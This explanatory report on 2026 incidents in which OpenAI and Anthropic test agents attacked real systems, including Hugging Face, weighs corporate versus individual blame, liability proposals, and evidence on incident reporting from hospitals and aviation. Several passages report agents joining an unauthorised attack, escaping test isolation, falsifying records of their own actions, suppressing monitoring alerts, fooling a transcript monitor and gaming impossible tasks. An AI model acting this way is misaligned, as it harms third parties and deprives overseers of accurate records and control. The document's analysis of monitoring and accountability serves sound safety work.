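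The timeline by Nguyen and colleagues has a mistake that makes OpenAI's staff look worse. It lists the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the alert of June 27, but METR counted them in July, on a new board that the agents built after OpenAI had wiped the old one. The June responders had not seen anything on that scale. Nguyen and colleagues also call it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms, but NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) shows that the reason for the dismissals is in dispute.

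Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the breach. She adds that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its products are. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) worries that self-serving hype will lead regulators to the wrong fixes.

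The companies' changing explanations give these critics some support. OpenAI first understood the breach mainly as a security problem and later attributed it to models that used misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Anthropic's explanation changed in a similar way between July and September. OpenAI's August blog post described "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of each step in the attack, but it leaves out the people who started the test, turned off safeguards and restarted it.

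### Whether the model can also be a cause

Anthropic's evidence that the models' behaviour contributed is still strong. When its researchers re-ran the incidents with altered evidence, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 carried on until the researchers gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. Both models had the same kind of open connection, so the connection alone cannot explain the difference.

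METR and Redwood Research reached a compatible conclusion about OpenAI. They found that some agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers checked contained small falsifications.

But some of the behaviour arose from how OpenAI had set up the test. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the software flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be used as intended. The test's creators had not meant this. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing them beforehand might have prevented much of the trouble, although some may have been very hard rather than impossible.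 Anthropic now tells outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution.

Nguyen and colleagues can be right about who should answer for the incidents even if they are wrong to treat the models' behaviour as a distraction. If a zoo leaves a cage open and a tiger injures a visitor, the zoo is responsible, even though the tiger's aggression is a cause of the injury. The keepers also need to know which animals are aggressive.

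The models' behaviour can even strengthen the case against a company. An executive can justify a weak sandbox more easily if nobody had reason to expect a model to try to escape. Anthropic wrote that its models' faults were more severe than those it had reported before, but not new in kind. That makes the faults more foreseeable and reliance on one layer of defence harder to justify. A lawyer who refused to discuss misalignment could not use this evidence.

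The one real disagreement is over whether better management would have been enough. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were beyond control, and OpenAI's claim that its monitoring software would have raised the alarm before the breach supports them. Irregular writes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, but warns that this may change as models improve. Mythos 5's reasoning has already fooled one of Anthropic's monitors. Executives who responded only by tightening procedures would be relying on safeguards that future models may get past.

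### What outside investigators have examined

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's management comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their review therefore provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about the managers, and it does not endorse OpenAI's response.

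Even the claim that monitoring software would have caught the July attack needs checking. For its wider review of the records, OpenAI tuned its monitors to detect the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. An independent investigator would want to know whether the claim is about the version available in July or one improved with hindsight.

METR has asked for independent researchers to get much more access in future cases, so that they can run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. It mainly wants to find out why a model misbehaved and which parts of its training led to it. Investigators with that access could also ask who set the deadlines, but they would need a mandate to do so.

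The investigation of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing, is a good precedent. An independent board examined NASA's budgets, schedules and chain of command as well as the foam, and drew on Vaughan's work. It concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. NASA had lost a second crew partly because it had again become used to a recurring fault.

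Anthropic's agreement with METR may come closer to that model than OpenAI's did. It lasts for an initial eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also speak to employees, so it could ask how much time they had to check that the tests were offline.

### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

American states have moved faster than Congress. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and individual states had also opened inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Alabama's inquiry names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company.

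At least eight states had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws by mid-October, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The suits mainly concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users. The part about agents rests on the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing, so a state could win that part by proving that the company made false promises, without establishing who was to blame on June 27.

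California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the agents themselves. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the breach a predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of the general public. It wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports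 and stronger safeguards.

These are allegations, and the complaint is not always precise about fault. For example, it says OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs. Knowingly ignoring a warning sign is much worse than missing it, and the state will need OpenAI's internal messages to show which happened.

The defendants are OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation that controls it, and up to 100 unnamed parties. No executive is named so far. Including the foundation matters because, when OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments about how the foundation would control safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks those commitments, argues that the foundation must ultimately answer for the incident. A committee of the foundation's board also oversaw OpenAI's review of the breach, so the review may have covered the board's own oversight.

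### European fines and proposed laws

The European Union has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine under its AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would be up to $1.2 billion for a company with yearly sales of $40 billion, about the rate The Next Web reported for OpenAI in August. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research may cover this kind of testing. If they are right, a lab could face heavier penalties for a model it has released than for a more dangerous one it is still testing.

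*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three main proposals before Congress in early December, none of them law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, deals most directly with blame because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An injured company would then have less need to prove which manager had been careless.

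In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, the legal scholar Porcaro similarly proposes that the law treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. A company that blasts must generally pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. This rule would compensate victims without a long dispute over whether the model or the managers were at fault, and it would give executives a reason to limit risky tests, but it would not identify what went wrong.

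Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* goes further and proposes a new corporate crime. Laws against hacking generally require someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI did. The new offence would fill that gap. It would also make every internal review legally riskier, since an honest account of a preventable mistake could become evidence in a prosecution.

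### Whether blaming the company blames nobody

A common objection to blaming a company is that it cannot feel ashamed or go to prison. Shareholders pay its fines, and the executive who approved a bad decision may have left with a bonus. Staff can also blame "the organisation" as a polite way to avoid saying who did what. Thompson raised the same objection to collective responsibility, and it applies to much of what the labs have published. For example, Anthropic admitted that it was producing environments too quickly but did not identify anyone who chose that pace.

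The best way to hold leaders to account is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Since 2016, large British banks have had to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager cannot blame a junior employee or claim that the matter belonged to another department.

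A lab could do the same for any test it runs without the usual safeguards. One executive would be answerable for isolation, one for monitoring and one for any decision to restart after an incident, and each would sign off before the test began. In July, the executive answerable for the restart would have had to ask what responders had found in June. Not having been told would be a poor excuse, because finding out would have been part of the job. The executives would also need the authority to delay a release, because otherwise they would be blamed for incidents they had no power to prevent.

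Penalties for leaders need the same care as penalties for engineers. An executive who funded the monitoring team properly but was unlucky deserves better treatment than one who refused the team's requests, even if only the first had an incident. Boards could review the requests that executives turned down and reduce the pay of those who repeatedly refused cheap precautions. Boards would then be judging decisions rather than outcomes, and could do so even in a year without a breach.

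### Lawyers and incident reviews

The other serious objection is that liability makes companies secretive. Once a lawsuit is likely, a company has good reason to run its investigation through lawyers, because American law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Staff may then learn little about what went wrong, and other labs may learn nothing.

OpenAI's case suggests this worry is realistic. The company hired outside experts to help its lawyers, and has not yet published its findings about how staff handled the early warnings. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The state has also used OpenAI's openness against it. According to Boone, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the company's own report that internal agents had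 suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. Another lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

But legal privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers, and does not generally protect the underlying facts. The June alert, the on-call instructions and the messages approving the July restart existed before any lawyer became involved, so a court can usually order OpenAI to hand them over. Removing liability would not guarantee openness, because a company also has commercial reasons to hide its mistakes. OpenAI published its most detailed report three weeks after 15 states had told it to preserve its records, so the prospect of legal action did not stop it from disclosing a great deal about its agents, though it said much less about its managers.

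Aviation separates finding the causes of an accident from deciding who is liable. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes, and the law bars parties in damages suits from using its reports as evidence. An injured passenger can still sue the airline, but has to prove the case with other evidence. Congress could give an AI investigator's reports the same protection, and give the investigator power to interview employees and publish its findings about managers. Until then, a lab could ask an outside group to write a factual account of who decided what, and leave its lawyers to argue separately about whether those decisions were negligent. The account would have no special protection in court, so executives would have to accept that publishing it might cost the company money.

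## Whether punishment reduces reporting

Employees who expect punishment have reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, as do companies that expect lawsuits. The five views of blame differ mainly over how much the threat of punishment makes employees hold back. Supporters of blameless review think that even a small risk of discipline will silence people. Those who want individuals held to account have to assume that an organisation can punish clear breaches and still hear about honest mistakes. Most of the evidence suggests that fear keeps people quiet, but very little of it separates the effect of punishment from the effects of other things that discourage reporting.

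### Willingness, reports and harm

Researchers have measured three different things, which people often confuse:

- Stated willingness is what people say they would do. A survey might ask nurses whether they would report giving a wrong dose that did no damage.
- Reports filed are the forms that an organisation actually receives.
- Harm is the number of patients, passengers or outsiders who get hurt.

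People who see the value of reporting errors do not always report them. *Doctors Under-reporting Medical Errors To Hospitals, Study Suggests* describes a survey in which 84% of physicians believed that reporting errors could improve care, but only 55% knew how to report one and 39% knew which kinds to report.

The number of reports is also hard to interpret. Suppose a lab's staff make 100 mistakes a year that could expose a test to the internet, and report 20 of them. The lab then promises not to punish honest mistakes, and the next year it receives 40 reports. At least three explanations fit:

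| | Mistakes made | Share reported | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promise | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| After, if staff became more careless | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| After, if staff became more open | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| After, if staff became both more careful and more open | 80 | 50% | 40 |

The lab sees only the last column. To find out which explanation is right, it needs a count of mistakes that does not depend on anyone's honesty, such as one made by searching the logs of a random sample of tests.

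The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, once misread a count like this. According to *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress (Moore, 1987), the FAA often cited a falling number of reported near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe after a strike in 1981, when three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers lost their jobs. A consumer group then discovered that many reports had never reached the agency's database. The FAA raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589, which showed that reports had been rising.

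Even the corrected figures did not predict the number of collisions. The FAA recorded 777 near collisions in 1985, but that year's 24 actual collisions were the second-lowest total in 20 years, and the agency found no statistical correlation between the two. Collisions are so rare that a real link would be hard to detect. Still, a lab that receives more near-miss reports cannot assume it has become safer or more dangerous.

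### Edmondson's hospital units

In the best-known study of this problem, published in 1996, Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with better leaders had more drug errors on record, though she had expected them to make fewer. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her paper, the study covered eight randomly chosen units at two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors that had harmed or could have harmed someone per 1,000 days of patient care. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a questionnaire about how their unit worked.

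Units that rated their nurse manager more highly as a coach had more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Edmondson's explanation was that staff in well-led units were more willing to reveal their errors. Another researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the questionnaires, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit clearly out of place.

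The best support for Edmondson's explanation is that coaching correlated more strongly with errors known only because someone had volunteered them (0.79) than with errors that also turned up in the charts (0.31). If the well-led units had made more mistakes, more errors should have turned up in their charts. Drug reactions that involved no mistake had no relationship with leadership, which makes it less likely that the better managers just had sicker patients.

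But the study covered only eight units, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The question closest to punishment, about whether mistakes are "held against you", had a correlation of only 0.44, which was not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence about good managers than about penalties. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so nobody knows whether patients were safer in the open units.

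Units differed widely even within one hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson attributes the differences to small work groups of 4 to 20 people and their particular doctors and nurse managers, rather than to the culture of the whole organisation. A nurse in one punitive unit said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old" after a mistake.

### Immunity for pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which covers American pilots, controllers and other aviation workers, is the longest-running test of protecting people who report. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces the ASRS to a failed FAA programme to collect safety reports, which began in 1975 after an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme because they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study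 of near collisions, and because they were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them.

In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, which both agencies called an "honest broker", to receive the reports. NASA aimed to remove all names within 72 hours. If someone reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved. The scheme excluded accidents and crimes, and NASA passed those reports on with the names attached. The FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct if it had evidence from another source.

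The FAA's head tried to remove this "blanket immunity" in 1979 because the agency thought it interfered with enforcement, but he compromised after pilots' groups and others objected. The present terms are narrower. According to the magazine Flying, the violation must be inadvertent and must not reveal a lack of competence. The pilot must file within 10 days and have committed no other violation in the previous five years.

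Reports have risen from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Air traffic also grew, but at the 5% a year that Moore expected in 1987, it would take almost 50 years to grow as much. Pilots evidently use the system, but it is less clear which part of it led them to do so, because the waiver, the removal of names, NASA's involvement and the support of pilots' organisations all began at about the same time.

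The waiver also works as a reward. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace and suspects a controller noticed has a strong reason to file a report. But the waiver is valuable only because the FAA can punish pilots who do not file. ASRS is therefore evidence for keeping penalties and exempting people who report honest mistakes, which is close to the view that organisations should sort acts by culpability.

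People may also report more readily when an event is nobody's fault. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Pilots have little reason to be ashamed of hitting a bird, although the damage would also be hard to hide.

### Denmark's law

Since January 2004, Denmark's Act on Patient Safety has required front-line health staff to report adverse events and hospital owners to act on the reports. It has also protected staff from sanctions for reporting. Staff reported 5,740 events in the first twelve months, according to Anhoej and Pedersen in *The Danish patient safety experience*.

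The Health Foundation, a British charity, describes an evaluation of the law's first two years. When an adverse event involved a physician, the physician reported it 85% of the time, compared with 89% for nurses, and very few people kept quiet for fear of sanctions. Those rates probably depend on staff remembering and admitting which events they had not reported. A later Danish estimate was that only about 4% of incidents reached the national database. The two sources may use different definitions of an incident, but the gap is so wide that the higher rates are not a reliable guide to how often staff report.

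Denmark later faced the problem in the numerical example. Reports fell 16%, from 51,039 in 2013 to 42,797 in 2016. In CPH Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017), an official from a patient-safety organisation said she could not tell whether the drop reflected random variation or a real decrease in incidents.

The effect on patients is also unknown. Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010), in *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, reviewed the literature, interviewed key people and found no evidence that the Act had made patients safer, despite the substantial resources spent on reporting. Perhaps nobody had measured safety well enough. The Act also introduced both a duty to report and protection for reporters, so we cannot tell from the number of reports how much the protection contributed.

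### Surveys and a vignette experiment

Health workers regularly tell researchers that fear affects whether they report errors. AONL's *Nurses fearing retaliation don't report medication errors, near misses*, a notice from an American association of nurse leaders, summarises a review of 42 studies published between 1990 and 2023. The main influence on nurses' decisions to report was how they expected superiors, colleagues and patients to react. AHRQ's *Nurses' safety motivation*, a US government agency's summary of a survey, describes nurses as more willing to report errors when they expect to receive feedback that is not punitive.

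Many hospitals also use standard questionnaires on safety culture, in which staff rate how punitively their employer responds to errors and how often people report them. *Assessing Patient Safety Culture in Hospital Settings*, a review of such surveys, describes hospitals that scored poorly on both. The two may not be causally linked, however, because the same people answered both questions, and someone who is unhappy at work may give low marks to everything.

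A stronger design would be to tell randomly chosen groups of staff different things about penalties and count their reports. No published trial seems to have done this. The nearest experiment is *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, which gave healthcare workers short descriptions of errors and broken rules and asked whether they would speak up. Changing the details of a scenario moved the share who said they would speak up by about 25 percentage points on average. For a colleague who had forgotten to disinfect their hands, the share ranged from 45% to 81%. The colleague was a senior doctor in the two scenarios where people were least willing to speak up.

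The result suggests that people weigh the other person's power before they speak. But challenging a colleague is different from reporting your own mistake to an employer who might punish you, and the participants faced no real consequences. An AI lab could easily adapt the method by describing the same near miss to all its engineers and randomly varying the stated penalty, though it would learn only what they say they would do.

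### Biomedical laboratories and aviation

Laboratory scientists may resemble AI researchers more than nurses do, since they also work in small specialist teams on experiments that can go wrong. Vijayan (2025), in *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, interviewed 15 people who worked with infectious agents and five people from commercial aviation. Only two of the laboratory workers said their managers encouraged reporting. One had no reporting system, and the other 12 said people reported only serious incidents. The reasons they gave for not reporting other incidents included blame, the risk of looking clumsy, fear of losing their jobs, complicated paperwork and the new rules that tended to follow a report.

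A laboratory worker skipped the required goggles while removing HIV samples from a liquid nitrogen tank. The vials burst and drops got into the worker's eyes. The worker was so afraid of a scolding that a colleague had to do a lot of persuading to get the incident reported. In another laboratory, a centrifuge exploded, and colleagues blamed the last person to use it for not balancing the tubes, although nobody there balanced them properly.

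The aviation workers described a very different atmosphere, but said it had taken 15 to 20 years to develop. In the early 1990s, air traffic controllers belonged to what they called the "30-day club". Employers had to keep radar and voice recordings for 30 days, so a controller who had made a serious mistake said nothing until the recordings were gone. Another interviewee recalled an incident from about 1989 in which an internal investigation cleared the staff in a control tower. A prosecutor charged three of them anyway, and two were convicted but not sentenced. The interviewee said reporting in the organisation "simply stopped" overnight. This is the most direct account of prosecution silencing people, but it is one person's memory of events more than 30 years earlier, and it includes no figures.

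Fear still affects reporting in aviation. One interviewee thought that people are now more afraid of failing to report, which is illegal, than of what happens after they report. Another said that aircraft transmit so much data that pilots feel they "might as well" report. A third described new cabin crew who reported fatigue several times, had their probation extended and were then unable to stay in the job. Supervisors were willing to investigate whether long shifts or late nights out had caused the fatigue, but a new employee might well decide not to report it the next time.

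Vijayan recruited everyone through her own contacts. She asked the laboratory workers whether there was fear attached to reporting, but asked the aviation workers how their industry rewarded it. The contrast between the two groups is probably real, but may be smaller than it looks. The study cannot show how much of it results from protection, legal duties or constant monitoring.

### RaDonda Vaught

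Two criminal cases are the standard examples of how punishment might stop health workers from reporting errors. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative Versed from an automated cabinet. She typed "VE", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She overrode a safeguard, searched again and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the patient, who died after receiving it.

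Vaught reported the mistake promptly. Fortune (2022) reports that the hospital fired her, reached a confidential settlement with the family and did not tell the authorities about the error. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and she later received three years' probation. *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict*, published by the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, argues that prosecutors used her truthful report and harsh self-criticism against her. A nurse who read about the case could reasonably conclude that Vaught's honesty had made things worse for her.

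A few months after the verdict, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024). All of them thought the publicity might affect whether nurses reported errors promptly. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses had not reported them. Some also said they would no longer act on a doctor's spoken order, even if waiting for a written one delayed care. The accounts are believable, but the nurses were volunteers, and the researchers did not count reports before and after the verdict.

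Error reports increased at two large health systems, Cleveland Clinic and Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, in the year after the verdict, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*. Hackensack Meridian had fewer COVID-19 patients by then, had made its reporting form easier to reach and had started a monthly award for staff who reported a "good catch". These changes may have outweighed any fear of prosecution, and reports might have risen faster without the verdict. Health systems where reports fell would also have had less reason to talk to a journalist, so the article may have missed them.

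*Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) noted that even before the verdict, nurses worried about taking individual blame for system failures, although hospitals had been working on just culture for years. In 2024 Kentucky became the first American state to protect health workers from prosecution for unintentional errors. Comparing reports there with those in neighbouring states could show whether the threat of prosecution makes much difference to reporting.

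### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee paediatrician at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England when Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis in 2011. She had misdiagnosed him and failed to reassess him properly, on a day when the hospital was short-staffed and had technical failures. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a suspended sentence. In January 2018 the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, won a court case to strike her off the medical register. She won an appeal against that decision in August. Many doctors feared that courts could use their written training reflections as evidence against them, although people dispute how much Bawa-Garba's own reflections affected her case.

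A survey of English doctors happened to be under way at the time. *Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case* (Medisauskaite, Potts and colleagues, 2021) compared 253 doctors who answered before January 25, 2018, 149 between the two court rulings and 71 afterwards. Confidence that the regulator's disciplinary procedures were fair fell by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale between the rulings, then partly recovered. But doctors' intentions to reflect on their work or raise concerns did not change.

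This is the best study of either case because it has a baseline. It suggests that professionals can lose trust in whoever punishes them and still intend to speak up. However, different doctors answered in each period, and the researchers measured intentions rather than reports. The baseline also came almost two years after the conviction, so the survey may have missed any damage the trial itself did.

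Other surveys also found that fear of blame was common. In one that the BMJ described on its blog, 55% of doctors worried about being unfairly blamed for errors caused by system failings, and 49% said they practised defensively. The post gives no earlier figure for comparison. Fear may also exceed the risk of prosecution. *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughter* (Griffiths, 2026) examined all 192 known investigations of health workers that reached British prosecutors between 2007 and early 2018. Prosecutions averaged less than one a year, and many of the investigations concerned people who had knowingly done wrong, often to vulnerable patients in prisons and care homes. Staff at a lab that rarely punishes anyone could still be afraid if one case becomes famous and nobody knows how rare it is.

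### Punishing silence

Punishment can also increase reporting if it falls on people who keep quiet. Japanese law requires doctors to report unnatural deaths to the police. *Doctor as criminal* found that both doctors' reports of patient deaths and prosecutions of health workers rose significantly between 1998 and 2008. Many people attribute the rise in reports to doctors' fear of being prosecuted for not reporting, after news coverage of a few cases made the law well known. The researchers thought some doctors may simply have wanted to obey the law. The rise in reports could also have caused the rise in prosecutions.

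A penalty for failing to report an incident will probably work only where someone else is likely to discover it. Deaths are hard to conceal, so a doctor who fails to report one runs a serious risk of discovery, but a near miss may leave no trace. Employers had to keep the recordings that could expose the controllers in the 30-day club, but only for a month, so the controllers waited until the month had passed.

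### Time, feedback and paperwork

People keep quiet about incidents for several reasons, and fear may not be the main one. *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* surveyed 291 staff at a hospital in Dessie, Ethiopia. The odds of reporting incidents were about 70% lower among staff who feared a legal penalty than among those who did not, and lower by about the same amount among staff who said they got no feedback. Staff trained in reporting had 3.6 times the odds of those without training. All these estimates are imprecise, and people who seldom report may cite fear or lack of feedback as an excuse afterwards. Still, managers have little reason, on this evidence, to address fear but not feedback.

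The work that follows a report can resemble a punishment. *Exploring facilitators and barriers to medication error reporting among healthcare professionals* describes focus groups in Qatar in which health workers feared punishment, but one also complained that a report led to a letter, a meeting and repeated requests for explanation. Managers may see those steps as a thorough investigation, but they may discourage a busy nurse from reporting the next error.

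*I feel many of my reflections are forced* studied trainee family doctors in Britain who had trained abroad. Lack of time was their most common obstacle, but many were also still worried about the Bawa-Garba case. The British Sociological Association's *One in five resident doctors keep silent when witnessing unsafe clinical practices* also describes doctors who feared for their careers or did not believe anyone would act. Doctors who complained of bullying, harassment or discrimination were 25% more likely to stay silent. The increase was 11% for burnout and 8% for worries about careers or jobs.

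These other obstacles may explain why some just-culture programmes seem to have changed so little. Denmark removed sanctions for reporting but still captured only a small share of incidents. A promise not to punish does not help a doctor who does not know what to report, or one who has filed reports and heard nothing back. A written policy may also not change how a manager behaves. A laboratory supervisor told Vijayan that it took two or three years of encouragement before the team stopped seeing reports as negative, and even then people tended to leave out minor incidents.

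### The five views compared

| View of blame | Predicted effect on near-miss reports | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame no one | More reports, because staff have nothing to fear | Edmondson's hospital units, where staff with better managers volunteered more errors | Weak to moderate: several measures agree, but there were only eight units and penalties did not vary by design |
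| Sort the acts | More reports, if staff trust the line between honest error and recklessness | ASRS, which protects inadvertent violations and has received far more reports over time | Moderate: large and long-lasting, but with no comparison group |
| Repair the harm | More reports, because staff expect support | Mersey Care, where reports rose by 7% to 18% a year | Weak: one employer, and the rise began before most of the changes |
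| Hold individuals to account | Fewer reports of people's own mistakes, but possibly more if the penalty is for silence | Interviews after the Vaught verdict; Medisauskaite and colleagues on Bawa-Garba; *Doctor as criminal* on Japan | Weak and mixed: much evidence of fear, little of any change in reports |
| Hold the company and its leaders to account | More reports inside the company if blame moves away from junior staff, but perhaps less disclosure to outsiders | No direct study; Vanderbilt's silence about Vaught's error is one example of a hospital protecting itself | Very weak |

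The evidence is strongest for sorting acts, mainly because aviation has done it for a long time and on a large scale. No study has compared any two of the five views in similar workplaces. The predictions can also be true at the same time. An employer could protect honest mistakes, punish people who hide evidence and support anyone distressed by an incident, and nothing in these studies suggests this would reduce reporting.

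### From nurses and pilots to AI engineers

The findings about managers probably apply to AI labs better than the others do. Engineers, like nurses, work in small groups and can see how their boss treated the last person who admitted a mistake. If Edmondson was right that openness varies from team to team, a lab's company-wide policy may matter less than how each team's manager behaves. Labs should therefore compare reporting between teams as well as over time.

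AI engineers face a different threat from nurses, who can lose a licence or, very rarely, face a criminal trial for an honest mistake. Engineers do not need a licence, so most probably worry more about losing their job, their access to important projects or their reputation in a small field. That could make them less afraid than nurses. But their employer controls most of those things, and ASRS protects pilots only from penalties imposed by the regulator. The FAA's failed programme of 1975 may be the better comparison for a lab that asks staff to report directly to the executives who could dismiss them. Staff may want someone outside the chain of command to receive the reports, as pilots wanted someone other than the FAA.

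A lab's logs should also make hiding a mistake less attractive, much as flight data does for pilots. This works only if people believe someone will look. An engineer who knows that nobody reads the logs can expect a mistake to go unnoticed, much as a nurse alone with a patient's chart can. Anthropic had the transcripts of its January incident but took about seven months to learn of it.

Labs could use those logs to measure candour separately from error, which Edmondson could not do. Each month, a small team could examine a random sample of test runs, count the mistakes and near misses, and check how many of them staff had already reported. If the team finds ten and staff had reported two, the reporting rate is about 20%. Aviation regulators do something similar when they audit an air traffic control unit. One of Vijayan's interviewees said that if a safety manager has received 10 reports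 and the regulator has 30, the auditors look into the difference. The team would have to keep names out of its results, because engineers who saw colleagues disciplined after an audit would soon learn to keep their mistakes out of the logs as well as out of their reports.

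## How near misses surface inside AI labs

Hospitals depend on staff to report near misses because there is often no other record of them. AI labs, however, keep detailed transcripts of their models' tests, including the models' written reasoning and the commands they run. A lab can search those transcripts months later without asking anyone to admit a mistake. Such searches have found serious incidents that no employee had reported, but they reveal much more about the models than about the people running the tests.

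### Searching the transcripts

In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The agent found six runs, or about one in 23,000, in which Claude had attacked real systems. A person reading a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them.

Anthropic later discovered that the agent's search had missed another set of tests connected to the internet, which included the January incident. An accurate list of how each test was connected would have prevented this, but neither Anthropic nor its contractor seems to have had one.

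Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked another serious break-in, but less informative about near misses, which are by definition less serious. The first stage could also have skipped a model that got into Anthropic's own systems without using the internet, or a broken test that made a dangerous model look harmless. Finding four known incidents is only a small test of the method. Anthropic could test it better by planting a few hundred invented incidents of varying severity among the transcripts and counting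 how many the search finds.

The type of monitor also affects which incidents a lab finds. Anthropic tried several kinds on the records of its incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The filters that come with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three main incidents, and a filter from its coding tool would have blocked two. The software that reads transcripts afterwards, which Mythos 5's reasoning had fooled, caught the other incidents. A lab that searches its records with only one kind of monitor may therefore repeat the same oversight millions of times.

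OpenAI has also learned from old records. It now dates agents' first file on its shared download service to April 20, five weeks before any employee is known to have noticed agents misusing the service. Investigators could reconstruct much of this because responders kept a copy of the service's storage when they took it offline on July 5. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replayed the July attack to its new monitors in October, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Hindsight may have contributed to this result, as it may have to a similar one OpenAI announced in August.

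Models can also interfere with the records, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do, so a lab should store its logs where the models under test cannot reach them.

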